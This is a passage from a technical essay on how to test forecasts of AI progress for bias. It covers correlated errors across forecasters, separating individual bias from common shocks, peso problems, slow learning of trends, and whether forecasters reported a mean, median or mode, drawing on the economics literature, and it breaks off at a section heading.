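Forecast errors are correlated across time when forecasts overlap, and across forecasters within a single target period because they face the same shocks. Schuh found that essentially every forecaster underpredicted growth in 1996–2000. Because these forecasters shared the same shocks, their agreement does not amount to some 40 separate confirmations of bias.

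Suppose N forecasters have errors with the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two of them is r. The variance of the average adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ², and divides by N²:

Var(ē) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = (σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)r]

With independent errors it would be σ²/N. The effective number of observations is the number of independent errors that would give the same variance:

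N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

For 400 forecasters and a correlation of r = 0.6, the effective number of independent forecasters is 400 / 240.4, or about 1.7. Adding more forecasters never raises this number above 1/r.

| Correlation between forecasters | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 400 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
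| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Suppose the errors of these 400 people have a standard deviation of 10 points, counting variation both between people and between years, and average +8 points in one year. With a correlation of 0.6, the common shock accounts for 60% of the variance and individual differences for 40%. The standard deviation within that year is therefore only 6.3 points, so the ordinary standard error is 6.3 / 20, or 0.32, and t is about 25. The correct standard error, which includes the common shock, is 7.8 points, giving a t of about 1. The evaluator could not detect this problem from one year's answers, because estimating the correlation requires several target periods.

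Spiro (2026) applies the simple test in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 settled yes/no questions from Metaculus, and ran a t-test on each model's mean signed error across the questions. The average of outcome minus forecast was −0.118 for GPT-4o, −0.071 for Claude and −0.140 for Gemini, so all three gave "yes" too high a probability on average. Spiro reports these averages as positive because he subtracts the outcome from the forecast. The questions covered politics, health, economics and other subjects, so these figures don't show whether the models expect too much or too little AI progress.

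Spiro also found an average correlation of 0.77 between the three models' errors. Three models with that correlation provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, so finding that all three lean towards "yes" adds little to finding that one does. For human crowds, he cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At those values, the 421 respondents to the AI Digest survey would be equivalent to between 3 and 10 independent forecasters.

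The t-tests depend on the correlation between errors on different questions. Spiro's averages and Brier scores imply t values of about −6.8, −4.3 and −8.3 if the 568 errors are independent. If the correlation averaged only 0.01, the effective number of questions would fall to 85 and the t values to −2.6, −1.7 and −3.2. With an average correlation of 0.05, none of the t values would be significant.

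For Spiro's questions, the average correlation may well be close to zero, because they cover many subjects over seven years and an event that makes "yes" more likely on one question can make it less likely on another. A set of AI questions lacks these offsetting effects, since a surge in funding would push nearly all the signed errors up at once.

The simplest remedy is to average all the errors for each target period and apply the t-test to those averages. The sample size is then the number of periods, whether 10 or 10,000 people took part.

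### Separating individual bias from common shocks

Davies and Lahiri (1995), in *A new framework for analyzing survey forecasts using three-dimensional panel data*, set out a model for surveys in which many people forecast many target periods at several horizons. It has the same three parts as the equation introduced earlier, but the common shock now also depends on the horizon:

e(i,t,h) = b(i) + c(t,h) + u(i,t,h)

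where h is the horizon. The common shock c(t,h) is the sum of everything unexpected that happened over that horizon and affected everyone. A forecast made two years before the target date therefore contains all the shocks in a forecast made one year before, plus those of the earlier year.

A forecaster's estimated bias is the average of their errors over all target periods and horizons. Subtracting each forecaster's estimated bias from their errors, then averaging across forecasters for a given period and horizon, gives the estimated common shock. The remaining error is the estimate of individual noise.

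In this invented example, three people forecast a benchmark score one year ahead in each of four years, and the entries are their errors in points.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | +9 | 0 | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Dev | +10 | +1 | +8 | +1 | +5 |
| Elif | +11 | +5 | +11 | +1 | +7 |
| Average | +10 | +2 | +8 | 0 | +5 |
| Estimated common shock | +5 | −3 | +3 | −5 | |

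Elif's error in year 2 was +5. Her estimated bias of +7 and the common shock of −3 account for +4 of it, and the remaining +1 is noise. An evaluator who treated all 12 errors as independent would get a t of 3.7 for the overall average of +5 and conclude that the group was biased. The test on the four yearly averages gives a t of 2.1, well below the 3.2 needed to conclude that.

The method forces the estimated shocks in the table to add up to zero, which assigns the whole average error to bias. Biases of −2, 0 and +2, with common shocks of +10, +2, +8 and 0, would fit the same 12 errors equally well. Subtracting any number from everyone's bias and adding it to every common shock leaves all the errors unchanged, so we can't tell from these errors alone which version is right.

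The first version is reasonable over a long record because unpredictable shocks tend to cancel. The average of T independent common shocks has a standard deviation of σ_c/√T, where σ_c is the standard deviation of one shock. This is a tenth of σ_c over 100 periods and half of σ_c over four. With few target periods, we cannot distinguish a bias that all forecasters share from the average common shock.

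The differences between forecasters can be estimated because they all faced the same shocks. Elif's errors exceeded Cara's by 2, 5, 6 and 3 points. These differences average 4, with a t-statistic of 4.4, which is significant even with only four years of data. This is good evidence that Cara and Elif differ in bias, but not that either is biased towards slow progress. For example, the average difference is consistent with a bias of −4 for Cara and none for Elif, or with none for Cara and +4 for Elif.

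### When a better test stopped finding bias

By the late 1980s, many economists had tested forecasts of inflation and concluded that forecasters did not use their information rationally. In *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, Keane and Runkle (1990) tested the individual forecasts of a panel of professionals and did not reject rationality. They gave four reasons why their result differed from the earlier ones.

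One was that they used individual forecasts instead of averages, since averaging can distort a regression. Suppose each forecaster has some private information and uses it perfectly. The average forecast will still respond too weakly to the group's combined information, so the slope in a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression can exceed 1 even though no individual made a mistake. The average error doesn't have this problem, as long as the same people answer every time.

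They also compared the forecasts with the first official figures rather than later revisions. Webb found that in the 1970s, the first official estimates of one measure of US inflation were biased predictors of the revised figures, so someone who forecast every first estimate exactly would have failed a test based on the revisions. Epoch AI's correction of the OSWorld score raises the same issue for AI forecasts.

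Thirdly, Keane and Runkle argued that professionals have economic incentives to report what they really expect. Respondents to an unpaid survey may not.

The remaining reason was a new way of calculating standard errors that stays valid when forecasters' errors are correlated. If all forecasters miss a rise in oil prices, their errors for that quarter do not count as separate evidence against rationality. Accounting for this makes the standard errors larger, so results that looked decisive may no longer be significant.

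According to Schuh, Bonham and Cohen showed in 1995 that Keane and Runkle's test of whether forecasters had used all available information was flawed, and that the price forecasts had neglected some of it. Keane and Runkle accepted this but argued that their critics' method might have problems too. Schuh also objects that Keane and Runkle's approach requires the regression slope to be the same for every forecaster, which the data contradict. More generally, larger standard errors make it harder to reject rationality whether or not forecasters are rational, so a failure to reject can mean either that there is no bias or that there are too few data to show it.

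### A test that allows for a common shock

A common shock and a shared bias have the same effect on the average error, so one response is to test the spread of forecasts against the spread of outcomes instead, as D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel (2020) do in *Rationalizing Rational Expectations*. They had in mind surveys in which many people each predict something about themselves, such as their own earnings.

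If people's expectations are rational, each outcome is equal to the expectation plus a surprise that averages zero whatever the expectation was. Adding such surprises leaves the mean unchanged and can only make the distribution wider. The outcomes must therefore have the same mean as the forecasts and be at least as spread out, in the sense that for every number k,

E[max(0, k − Y)] ≥ E[max(0, k − F)]

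where Y is an outcome, F a forecast and E the average over the population. The test doesn't need to match each person's forecast with that person's outcome, because it uses only the two distributions.

A recession would lower everyone's earnings, so mean earnings would differ from the mean forecast even if every forecast were rational. The authors therefore estimate the common shock as the difference between the two means, subtract it from every outcome, and test only the condition about spread.

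To apply the same steps to an invented example, suppose experts forecast gains of 5, 10, 30 and 35 points on four benchmarks, and the actual gains are 25, 25, 35 and 35. The means are 20 and 30, so the estimated common shock is +10. Subtracting it leaves outcomes of 15, 15, 25 and 25, which are less spread out than the forecasts. Surprises that average zero at each forecast level could not reduce the spread. In a large enough sample, this pattern would be evidence that the experts exaggerated the differences between benchmarks.

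Now suppose they forecast 15, 15, 25 and 25, and the actual gains are 15, 25, 35 and 45. The common shock is again +10, and subtracting it leaves 5, 15, 25 and 35. These are more spread out than the forecasts, in a way that is consistent with rationality, because the benchmarks with a forecast of 15 could have ended at 5 and 25, and those with a forecast of 25 at 15 and 35. The experts pass even if they habitually forecast 10 points too low on every benchmark. The test cannot detect a bias that is the same for everyone, because that bias is included in the estimated shock.

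The test also requires the evaluator to know how the shock affects outcomes, such as whether it adds the same amount to all of them or multiplies them all by the same factor. The shock can differ between groups that the evaluator can identify, such as coding and mathematics benchmarks. But D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues prove that if the shock is allowed to affect outcomes flexibly enough, almost any set of forecasts is consistent with rationality, and no test of this kind has useful power. For yes/no outcomes, the condition about spread holds automatically once the means agree, so the test only compares means, and a common shock can make those differ even if forecasters are rational.

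In data on Americans' expectations of their own earnings, the average expectation was close to the average outcome, so a comparison of means showed no problem. The basic version of the test, which compares the whole distributions and does not include a common shock, rejected rationality at the 1% level, although not among people with a college degree. A similar test of AI forecasts could show that experts exaggerate the difference between fast and slow benchmarks, but it could not show whether they expect too little progress overall.

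### How large a bias a short record can reveal

Before running a test, an evaluator can work out how large a bias would have to be for the test to have a good chance of finding it. Let σ be the standard deviation of the average error from one target period to the next. With many forecasters, this is almost entirely the common shock. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the average must be 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that threshold 80% of the time, the true bias must be a further 0.84 standard errors away, so the detectable bias is

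(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√T = 2.8σ/√T

where T is the number of independent target periods.

| Independent periods | Detectable bias in shock standard deviations | Detectable bias if σ is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 14 points |
| 8 | 1.0 | 10 points |
| 16 | 0.7 | 7 points |
| 32 | 0.5 | 5 points |

The formula assumes that the evaluator knows σ. If σ must be estimated from four periods, the detectable bias is even larger. A panel that underpredicts progress by 5 points every year, when a typical shock is 10 points, has a serious and correctable fault. With four years of data, the test would detect this bias only about 17% of the time. A nonsignificant result therefore provides almost no evidence that the panel is unbiased, and the confidence interval is much more informative.

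Adding forecasters does not help, because they share the same shocks. Adding benchmarks helps to the extent that different shocks affect them, so a question about robotics may add more information than a fifth question about coding. If the errors on any two benchmarks in the same year have a correlation of 0.5, the effective-number formula gives at most two independent observations a year, however many benchmarks there are, so four years give fewer than eight. Shorter target periods also help, but only if one quarter's shock does not continue into the next. Shocks often do continue when a new level of spending causes them.

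### Estimating the bias instead

To correct the next forecast, someone needs an estimate of the bias as well as a test of whether it is significant. The average error is the obvious estimate, but part of it is probably luck. A Bayesian estimate accounts for this by combining the average error with a prior, which describes how large a bias seemed plausible before anyone saw the errors.

Suppose the prior for the bias is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ, and each period's shock is normal with standard deviation σ. After T independent periods with an average error of ē, the estimated bias is

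ē × τ² / (τ² + σ²/T)

The fraction is the share of the average error counted as bias in the estimate. It rises with the number of periods and falls as the shocks get larger.

With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, a shock standard deviation of 1, four periods and an average error of 1.0, τ² and σ²/T are both 0.25, so the estimated bias is half the average error, or 0.5. If one unit is 10 points on a benchmark, the forecasts were too low by 10 points on average, and the best correction is to raise the next one by 5. The remaining uncertainty about the bias has a standard deviation of 0.35, which gives a 95% interval from −0.2 to +1.2 and a probability of about 92% that the bias is positive. A conventional test with a known σ would give a test statistic of 2.0 for the same data, just past the 5% threshold. An evaluator who then corrected by the full average error would raise the next forecast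 by 10 points, twice the correction estimated here.

The answer depends on the prior, and with four periods it depends on it heavily.

| Prior standard deviation of the bias | Estimated bias | Probability that the bias is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 92% |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 96% |

Economic forecasts give some idea of how large a bias is plausible. Schuh reports errors for economic growth, inflation, unemployment and two interest rates over 19 to 32 years. Dividing each average error by its standard deviation gives absolute values between 0.02 and 0.34, so a prior of 0.5 already allows for larger biases than experienced economic forecasters usually show. AI experts have had fewer chances to learn from their errors, so a wider prior may suit them better. Evaluators who disagree about this should report the estimate under several priors.

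The estimate also depends on the four years being independent. If shocks persist, so that four years contain only as much information as two independent ones, σ²/T rises from 0.25 to 0.5. With the prior of 0.5, the same average error of 1.0 gives an estimated bias of 0.33.

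## How unbiased forecasters can miss in the same direction for years

Forecasters who judge the odds correctly can still underpredict progress every year for a long time. This can happen because of one lasting shock, or because they correctly allowed for the risk of a disaster that never came. They may also need years of data to be sure that the pace of progress has changed, or decades to correct a wrong initial view of its long-run trend.

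### One shock, many errors

Suppose a forecaster predicts how long a task AI systems will be able to complete at the end of each of the next four years. Just after the forecast, an unexpected discovery permanently raises growth by 0.2 log units a year. The errors, measured as log ratios, are +0.2, +0.4, +0.6 and +0.8. By the fourth year the outcome is 2.2 times the forecast.

How the errors develop depends on how long the effect of the shock lasts.

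| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rises permanently by 0.2 a year | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| The level jumps once by 0.2 and stays there | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| The level jumps by 0.2 for one year only | +0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No shock, but the forecaster trims 0.2 from each year's growth | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |

The first and last rows are identical, so we need new forecasts to tell them apart, as with the imaginary panel that either trimmed its forecasts or met a funding surge. The forecasts of someone who recognises the faster growth after one year stop being too low on average, while those of someone who habitually trims stay too low.

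Shared shocks also make it much more likely that forecasts on different questions all miss in the same direction. If eight questions are independent, and each outcome is as likely to be above its forecast as below it, all eight outcomes will be above their forecasts one time in 256. If a single driver, such as spending on computation, determines the sign of all eight errors, the chance is one in two. Most sets of AI questions are somewhere in between. If the errors are normally distributed and any two have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is one in nine.

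Runs of errors in the same direction are common even when each year's shock is independent, as long as shocks permanently change the level. The error at the end of year 3 is then the sum of three shocks, so a fast first year raises all the later errors too. In a four-year forecast, all four errors are positive 27% of the time, compared with 6% if the errors themselves were independent. In an eight-year forecast, the figures are 20% and 0.4%.

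All these probabilities are for a direction chosen in advance. An evaluator who would have been equally struck by eight misses in the opposite direction should double them.

### Rare events and the peso problem

Suppose each year has a 10% chance of a surge worth +1.0. An unbiased forecast adds 0.1 a year for this, so the error is −0.1 in a year without a surge and +0.9 in a year with one.

| Surges in five years | Probability | Average signed error |
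|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | −0.1 |
| One | 33% | +0.1 |
| Two or more | 8% | +0.3 or more |

In most five-year records these forecasters seem to expect too much progress, although they have the odds exactly right.

Economists call this a peso problem. For much of the early 1970s, Mexico fixed the value of the peso in dollars. The forward rate, the price traders agreed on for pesos to be exchanged at a later date, was consistently below the fixed rate. It seemed to predict a devaluation, but for years none came. Then in 1976 Mexico let the peso float, and it lost almost half its value (Hajdini and Kurmann, 2024, *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*). If traders had seen a 5% chance each year of losing half their money, a forward rate 2.5% below the fixed one would have been reasonable, and it would have been too low in every year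 but the last.

Webb gives the example of Russian investors in 1916. If they saw some chance of a Bolshevik revolution, share prices would have been lower than companies' earnings seemed to justify. Similarly, inflation forecasts can be too low for years because forecasters allow for the possibility that the central bank will act firmly to reduce inflation, and it doesn't.

AI experts would seem too cautious if they allowed for a setback that didn't happen. Suppose they see a 10% chance each year of an event worth −1.0, such as a war that cuts off the supply of advanced chips. They subtract 0.1 from each year's forecast, so every year without a setback has an error of +0.1. The chance of five such years in a row is again 59%.

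A t-test can greatly overstate the evidence of bias in such a record. Suppose ordinary noise gives the yearly errors a standard deviation of 0.05. After five years without a setback, the average error is +0.1, its apparent standard error is 0.022 and t is 4.5. But the evaluator has estimated the spread only from years without a setback. The risk of a setback raises the true standard deviation to about 0.30, which would give a t of 0.7.

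A peso problem produces many small errors with the same sign and occasionally a large one with the opposite sign, which a fixed bias would not produce. Since that large error may not come for decades, evaluators need another way to check for a peso problem. Webb accepts that evaluators cannot rule one out completely, but points out that they can ask whether the changes people might plausibly have expected would account for the bias.

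In the AI example, the probability of a setback multiplied by its size has to equal the average error. If forecasts are too low by 0.5 a year and a setback would reduce progress by 1.0, the experts must have thought a setback had a 50% chance every year. If they were right, five years without one had only a 3% chance. Experts who gave full probability distributions should also have put substantial weight on very slow progress. If they did not, fear of a setback cannot explain their errors.

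### Changes that take time to recognise

The forecaster in the first example recognised faster growth after one year. That is an optimistic assumption, because one fast year may be luck. Suppose growth has averaged 0.5 log units a year, with a standard deviation of 0.2 from year to year, and there is a 10% chance that the average has just moved permanently to 0.7. Each year the forecaster updates this probability using Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of a change by how much more likely the latest growth figure is if the change has happened than if it hasn't. If growth is exactly 0.7 every year, each figure multiplies the odds by about 1.65.

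| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a change, at start of year | 10% | 15% | 33% | 58% | 79% | 91% |
| Error in the forecast of that year's growth | +0.18 | +0.17 | +0.13 | +0.08 | +0.04 | +0.02 |

The forecasts are too low ten years in a row, but the errors shrink, whereas a fixed bias would keep them at +0.18. The errors shrink more slowly when the data are noisier. If the standard deviation were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the forecaster would need nearly 18 years, rather than between four and five, to reach even odds that growth had changed.

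The forecasts are still unbiased because the first year's error averages −0.02 in the nine cases out of ten where growth did not change, which offsets the +0.18 in the tenth.

*Changing Beliefs and Systematic Rational Forecast Errors with Evidence from Foreign Exchange* (Lewis, 1989) applied this idea to the US dollar, which was stronger in the early 1980s than forward rates and surveys of traders had predicted. Around the autumn of 1981, Americans began to hold more money than past patterns implied. The Federal Reserve probably did not supply all the extra money at once, and the shortage would have strengthened the dollar.

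Lewis first modelled traders who knew what the new pattern would look like but not whether it had begun. In one version, the probability they assigned to a change stayed below 10% throughout 1982, rose to 55% in February 1983, fell back to 11% in April and reached 97% in August. Until they were convinced, they kept expecting too weak a dollar. On cautious assumptions, the model's average error was between 0.42 and 0.50, roughly half the actual forward-rate errors of 0.95 for the German mark and 1.08 for the British pound.

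Lewis partly assumed the speed of learning in this version, by supposing that traders were almost certain of the change by mid-1984 and working backwards. In a second version, the traders also had to learn what the new pattern looked like. They recognised it much more slowly, but the average errors were similar in size.

In *Are Inflation Expectations Rational?* (2005), Andolfatto, Hendry and Moran tested how often rational forecasters would fail a test for bias. They built a model economy in which the central bank changes its inflation target about once every ten years without telling anyone. People must infer the target from the interest rate alone, which also moves for temporary reasons. They simulated 1,000 histories of 20 years each and ran the joint Mincer–Zarnowitz test on the forecasts. At the 5% level, the test rejected the hypothesis that one-year-ahead forecasts were unbiased in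 38.1% of the histories.

Slow recognition was a minor cause. When people could see the target, the test still rejected 34.0% of the time. The main problem was that 20 years is a short record for a variable as persistent as inflation. In a simpler version of the model without policy changes, the rejection rate fell from 41.2% with 20 years of data to 15.2% with 125 years. Webb showed with random walks that the regression rejects too often when a series drifts, so these rates don't apply to a t-test on the average error.

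The errors in real surveys of inflation expectations look like the result of slow recognition. In the Livingston Survey of US economists, expectations were mostly too low while inflation was rising in the 1960s and 1970s, and mostly too high while it was falling afterwards. Andolfatto and colleagues cite tests that reject unbiasedness in each period separately but not in the two combined.

Forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff have the same pattern. Capistrán Carmona (2005), in *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts*, found that the staff underpredicted inflation until about 1979, when Paul Volcker became chairman and set out to bring it down, and overpredicted it after that. Earlier researchers had averaged the errors across both periods, from 1965 to 1991, found an average close to zero, and concluded that the forecasts were unbiased.

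A fixed bias could not explain why the staff first underpredicted inflation and then overpredicted it. Capistrán Carmona prefers the explanation that the Federal Reserve considered one kind of miss worse than the other. Staff who were slow to notice first that inflation was rising and then that it was falling would also have missed in both directions, but Capistrán Carmona argues that learning does not easily explain the change of sign or how long each run of errors lasted. The length of the second run is the stronger objection, because the staff were still overpredicting inflation in the first half of the 1990s, more than ten years after Volcker's appointment.

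Forecasters elsewhere have also been slow to recognise lower inflation. Duggal, in *Targeting inflation expectations*, used surveys of professional forecasters in 32 countries to study what happened after central banks adopted inflation targets. Inflation fell, but forecasters' expectations showed little systematic adjustment.

### Learning a long-run trend

Learning takes longer still when the forecaster has no particular new growth rate in mind and fast or slow spells last for several years. Suppose a forecaster estimates that long-run growth averages 0.5 log units a year, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for uncertainty about that average, and the true average is 0.7. Annual growth varies around the true average with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the years are independent, the forecaster closes half of the gap in four years, on average. If growth in consecutive years has a correlation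 of 0.8, each year after the first adds only a ninth as much information as an independent year would, and closing half of the gap takes 28 years.

These errors grow with the forecast horizon. The mistaken belief lowers the forecast of next year's growth by only 0.04, because that forecast depends mostly on this year's growth. The forecast for five years ahead is too low by 0.13, because the forecaster expects growth to have returned most of the way to its long-run rate by then. A forecaster who habitually trimmed 0.2 from every year's growth forecast would instead make the same error at every horizon.

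*Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) argues that slow learning of this kind can explain decades of errors by professional forecasters. Its main example is the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills, which the Survey of Professional Forecasters has covered since 1981. Rates fell for most of the time between then and 2019, and the forecasts were too high on average, with errors that grew steadily with the horizon.

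| Quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the survey (percentage points) | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.52 | −0.70 |
| Average error of the model's learners | −0.15 | −0.27 | −0.40 | −0.51 |

The learners in the second row use a simple model in which the interest rate y is the sum of two parts:

y(t) = μ(t) + x(t)

The first part, μ, changes only through shocks with permanent effects. The second, x, fades, with a fraction ρ of it left after each quarter. The best forecast for h quarters ahead is therefore

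μ(t) + ρ^h × x(t)

The learners observe only the total, so they have to estimate how much of each movement is permanent, how long the rest lasts (ρ), and what share of the shocks is permanent (γ). If their estimates of ρ and γ are too low, they treat a lasting fall in rates as mostly temporary and forecast a rebound. When rates fall further, they forecast another rebound.

Farmer and colleagues started the learners in 1951 with a range of beliefs about ρ and γ. The learners updated these beliefs by Bayes' rule as actual interest rates arrived, and made new forecasts each quarter from 1961. Their average starting belief was that only 9% of the variance of the shocks was permanent and that half of a temporary movement would disappear in about eight months.

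Farmer and colleagues chose these starting beliefs to reproduce the errors of real forecasters, so the close match in the table is not independent evidence. But they also argue from history that the beliefs were reasonable. Between 1727 and 1951, the yield on long-term British government bonds never rose above 6%, even during the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War. Forecasters in 1951 had no precedent for interest rates that climbed for three decades and then fell for nearly four. Much vaguer starting beliefs would also have barely changed the accuracy of the learners' forecasts.

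To measure how slow the learning is, the economists simulated 500 histories in which they knew the true values and the learners started with estimates that were too low. After almost 70 years, the average estimates of both ρ and γ were still well below the true values. One reason is that when interest rates turn out to be more persistent than expected, either the permanent shocks are larger or the temporary ones fade more slowly, and it is hard to tell which from quarterly data. Learning was much quicker when the learners already knew γ, but it still took decades.

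Whether errors keep the same sign also depends on the direction of the starting mistake. Among learners who underestimated persistence, the average correlation between one quarter's error and the next was 0.16, so an error tended to be followed by another of the same sign. Among those who overestimated it, the correlation was −0.34, because they took temporary movements for permanent ones and were surprised when these reversed. The correlation was about zero among learners whose beliefs were centred on the truth.

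The second example, CBO's forecasts of US economic growth from 1976 to 2019, is less convincing on average errors. The learners reproduced CBO's run of low forecasts in the late 1990s and the high ones after the 2008 recession. But their average error on two-year-ahead forecasts was −1.65 points, while CBO's was −0.27 and not statistically significant.

The theory doesn't apply to every variable. Farmer and colleagues expect forecasters to learn quickly when fluctuations are short-lived and steady in size, or when the same pattern keeps repeating, as with the seasons. AI progress meets neither condition if its pace can change for years at a time and there is no earlier cycle to learn from.

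If forecasters learn slowly about persistence, their errors should also change sign when a trend turns. Compared with what the full record later implied, the learners' estimate of the permanent part of interest rates was too low while rates rose in the 1960s and 1970s, and too high for most of the long decline. The survey's forecasts begin in 1981, so their average error comes almost entirely from the decline. A record of AI forecasts made only while progress was speeding up would be one-sided for the same reason.

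### Can these explanations excuse any record?

A defender of the experts can excuse almost any pattern of errors by calling it a peso problem if the errors stay on one side, a new regime if they change sign, or slow learning if they last for decades. This is a fair objection when someone picks the explanation after seeing the errors, but evaluators can answer it by working out beforehand what each explanation predicts. The table does this for the examples above, assuming that experts forecast the coming year's growth every January for ten years.

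| | Average error, years 1–5 | Average error, years 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting rise in growth, recognised after one year | +0.04 | 0 |
| Feared setback that never comes | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Feared setback that comes once, in year 8 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Lasting rise in growth, recognised gradually | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Slow learning about the long-run rate | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Fixed habit of trimming 0.2 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

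If errors are as large in the second five years as in the first, that counts heavily against a single change in growth, whether forecasters recognised it quickly or gradually. It does not rule out a feared setback, although ten years without one would have only a 35% chance. Slow learning is the hardest to distinguish from a small fixed bias, because its errors shrink by only about a seventh between the two periods. Forecasts for several years ahead are more informative in that case, since the slow learner's errors grow with the horizon. (Someone who has been surprised repeatedly should at some point start to expect more surprises, which is a separate test.)

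If traders in the early 1980s were learning about a single change in money demand, their errors should have disappeared once they recognised it. Lewis reports that the errors in forward rates and surveys persisted, and concludes that learning cannot be the only explanation. Some of the remaining error may have come from a peso problem, with traders anticipating changes in policy, and some may have been compensation for risk, which would mean that forward rates were not pure forecasts.

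Hajdini and Kurmann propose a more formal test. They assume forecasters know everything about the economy except which policy regime will come next. Even these forecasters make predictable errors in a limited sample, because they average over regimes that may not occur. They simulate such an economy many times and calculate how often its forecasts look as irrational as the real ones. When they applied the test to a standard model of the US economy with changes in monetary policy, it did not decisively reject rational forecasting. But they also fed the model the actual history of the US economy and compared its forecasts with surveys from the same years. Both sets of forecasts alternated between overreacting and underreacting to new information, but their patterns were generally quite different.

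## When a nonzero average error reflects what forecasters were asked or chose to report

Forecasters can hold correct beliefs, face no unusual shocks and still miss in one direction on average, because the number they report may not be the average of the outcomes they expect. Many people report the most likely outcome instead. Others may adjust their answer to protect their reputation, and sometimes a survey asks for something different from what the evaluator later scores.

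### Means, medians and modes

A point forecast can be the mean of the forecaster's distribution, the median (with even odds of an outcome above or below it) or the mode (the single most likely value). In a symmetric distribution with one peak, all three are the same. Quantities that grow by multiples usually have skewed distributions, because doubling adds more than halving takes away. The standard model for them is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome is normal. If that logarithm has mean m and standard deviation s, then

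mode = exp(m − s²), median = exp(m), mean = exp(m + s²/2)

The mean is therefore higher than the median by a factor of exp(s²/2).

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.58 on a log scale. The table assumes that this distribution is lognormal and exactly right.

| Number reported | Forecast (hours) | Expected error (hours) | Expected log error | Chance of an outcome above the forecast |
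|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 17.1 | +11.3 | +0.34 | 72% |
| Median | 24.0 | +4.4 | 0 | 50% |
| Mean | 28.4 | 0 | −0.17 | 39% |

With enough forecasts like this, a t-test on the errors in hours would reject her median even though it is correct. The problem grows with the horizon, because a correct median falls further below the mean and looks more like a forecast that underestimates each year's growth. If each year added the same amount of independent uncertainty, the mean would be almost twice the median after four years.

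The right test for median forecasts is the sign test, which checks whether half the outcomes fall above them and works for a distribution of any shape.

Evaluators can apply it directly if the survey asked for medians. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, asks its 339 experts for a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile for most quantities (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). For the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, the typical expert gave a median of 18% and a 25th percentile of 9%. If that uncertainty is symmetric in logits, the mean is about 23%, so a correct median has an expected error of +5 points. Adding quartiles to a survey takes little effort, and the 75th percentile shows whether the distribution is that skewed.

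### The most likely story

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes step by step how AI might overtake humans within a few years. The project describes it as a modal path, the course of events that seemed most likely, so scoring its dates as medians would be a mistake.

For dates, the skew has the opposite effect. A milestone can't arrive before today but may take decades, so its most likely date is usually earlier than its median date. If the wait is lognormal with a median of four years and a log standard deviation of 0.8, the mode is 2.1 years, and the milestone has a 79% chance of arriving later than that. People who report modes will therefore tend to look too cautious about quantities and too bold about dates, even if their beliefs are correct.

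When a scenario has many steps, its most likely path can also end earlier than the most likely date. If each of ten steps has an independent 30% chance of a six-month delay, no delay is the likelier outcome at every step, so the most likely path has no delays. But that path has only a 3% chance of occurring, and the most likely total is three delays, or 18 months.

Scenario writers can avoid this confusion by giving a median date for each main event alongside the story. Evaluators can then score those dates instead.

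### When nobody knows which number people gave

Most surveys don't specify whether respondents should report a mean, a median or a mode. For example, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks people what they believe their annual earnings will be in four months, and any of the three would be a reasonable answer. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019) developed a test for this situation in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*.

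Rational forecasts should have different properties depending on whether people report means, medians or modes. If they report means, their errors should average zero. If they report medians, outcomes above and below the forecast should be equally common. Modes are harder to test, because no simple function of the forecast and outcome averages zero only at the mode. The economists therefore focus on outcomes close to the forecast, using a narrower window when they have more data. A smooth distribution is flat at its peak, so outcomes just above a correct mode should be about as common as outcomes just below it.

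In all three cases, the property should hold given any information the forecaster had at the time, such as the previous outcome. Dimitriadis and colleagues test this for the mean, the median, the mode and every weighted mixture of them, and keep the mixtures that the data do not reject. If the data reject all of them, the forecasts are not rational under any of these measures. If the distribution is symmetric, the test can't show which measure forecasters used, but in that case the choice of measure doesn't matter.

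They applied this test to nearly 4,000 answers to the New York earnings question. The answers failed as means and as medians but passed as modes, which suggests that people reported the outcome they thought most likely. The answers of younger people with below-median incomes failed on every measure. The Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of US economic growth passed as means but failed as medians and modes, as expected of forecasts built with econometric models.

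AI forecasters who answer a vague question may well behave like the people in the earnings survey. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants who had to summarise a distribution in one number most often chose the mode. But testing which measure AI forecasters reported is of little use, because there are too few independent target periods. Almost any mixture of the mean, median and mode would be consistent with the data, so it is better to name the measure in the question.

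### When one kind of miss costs more

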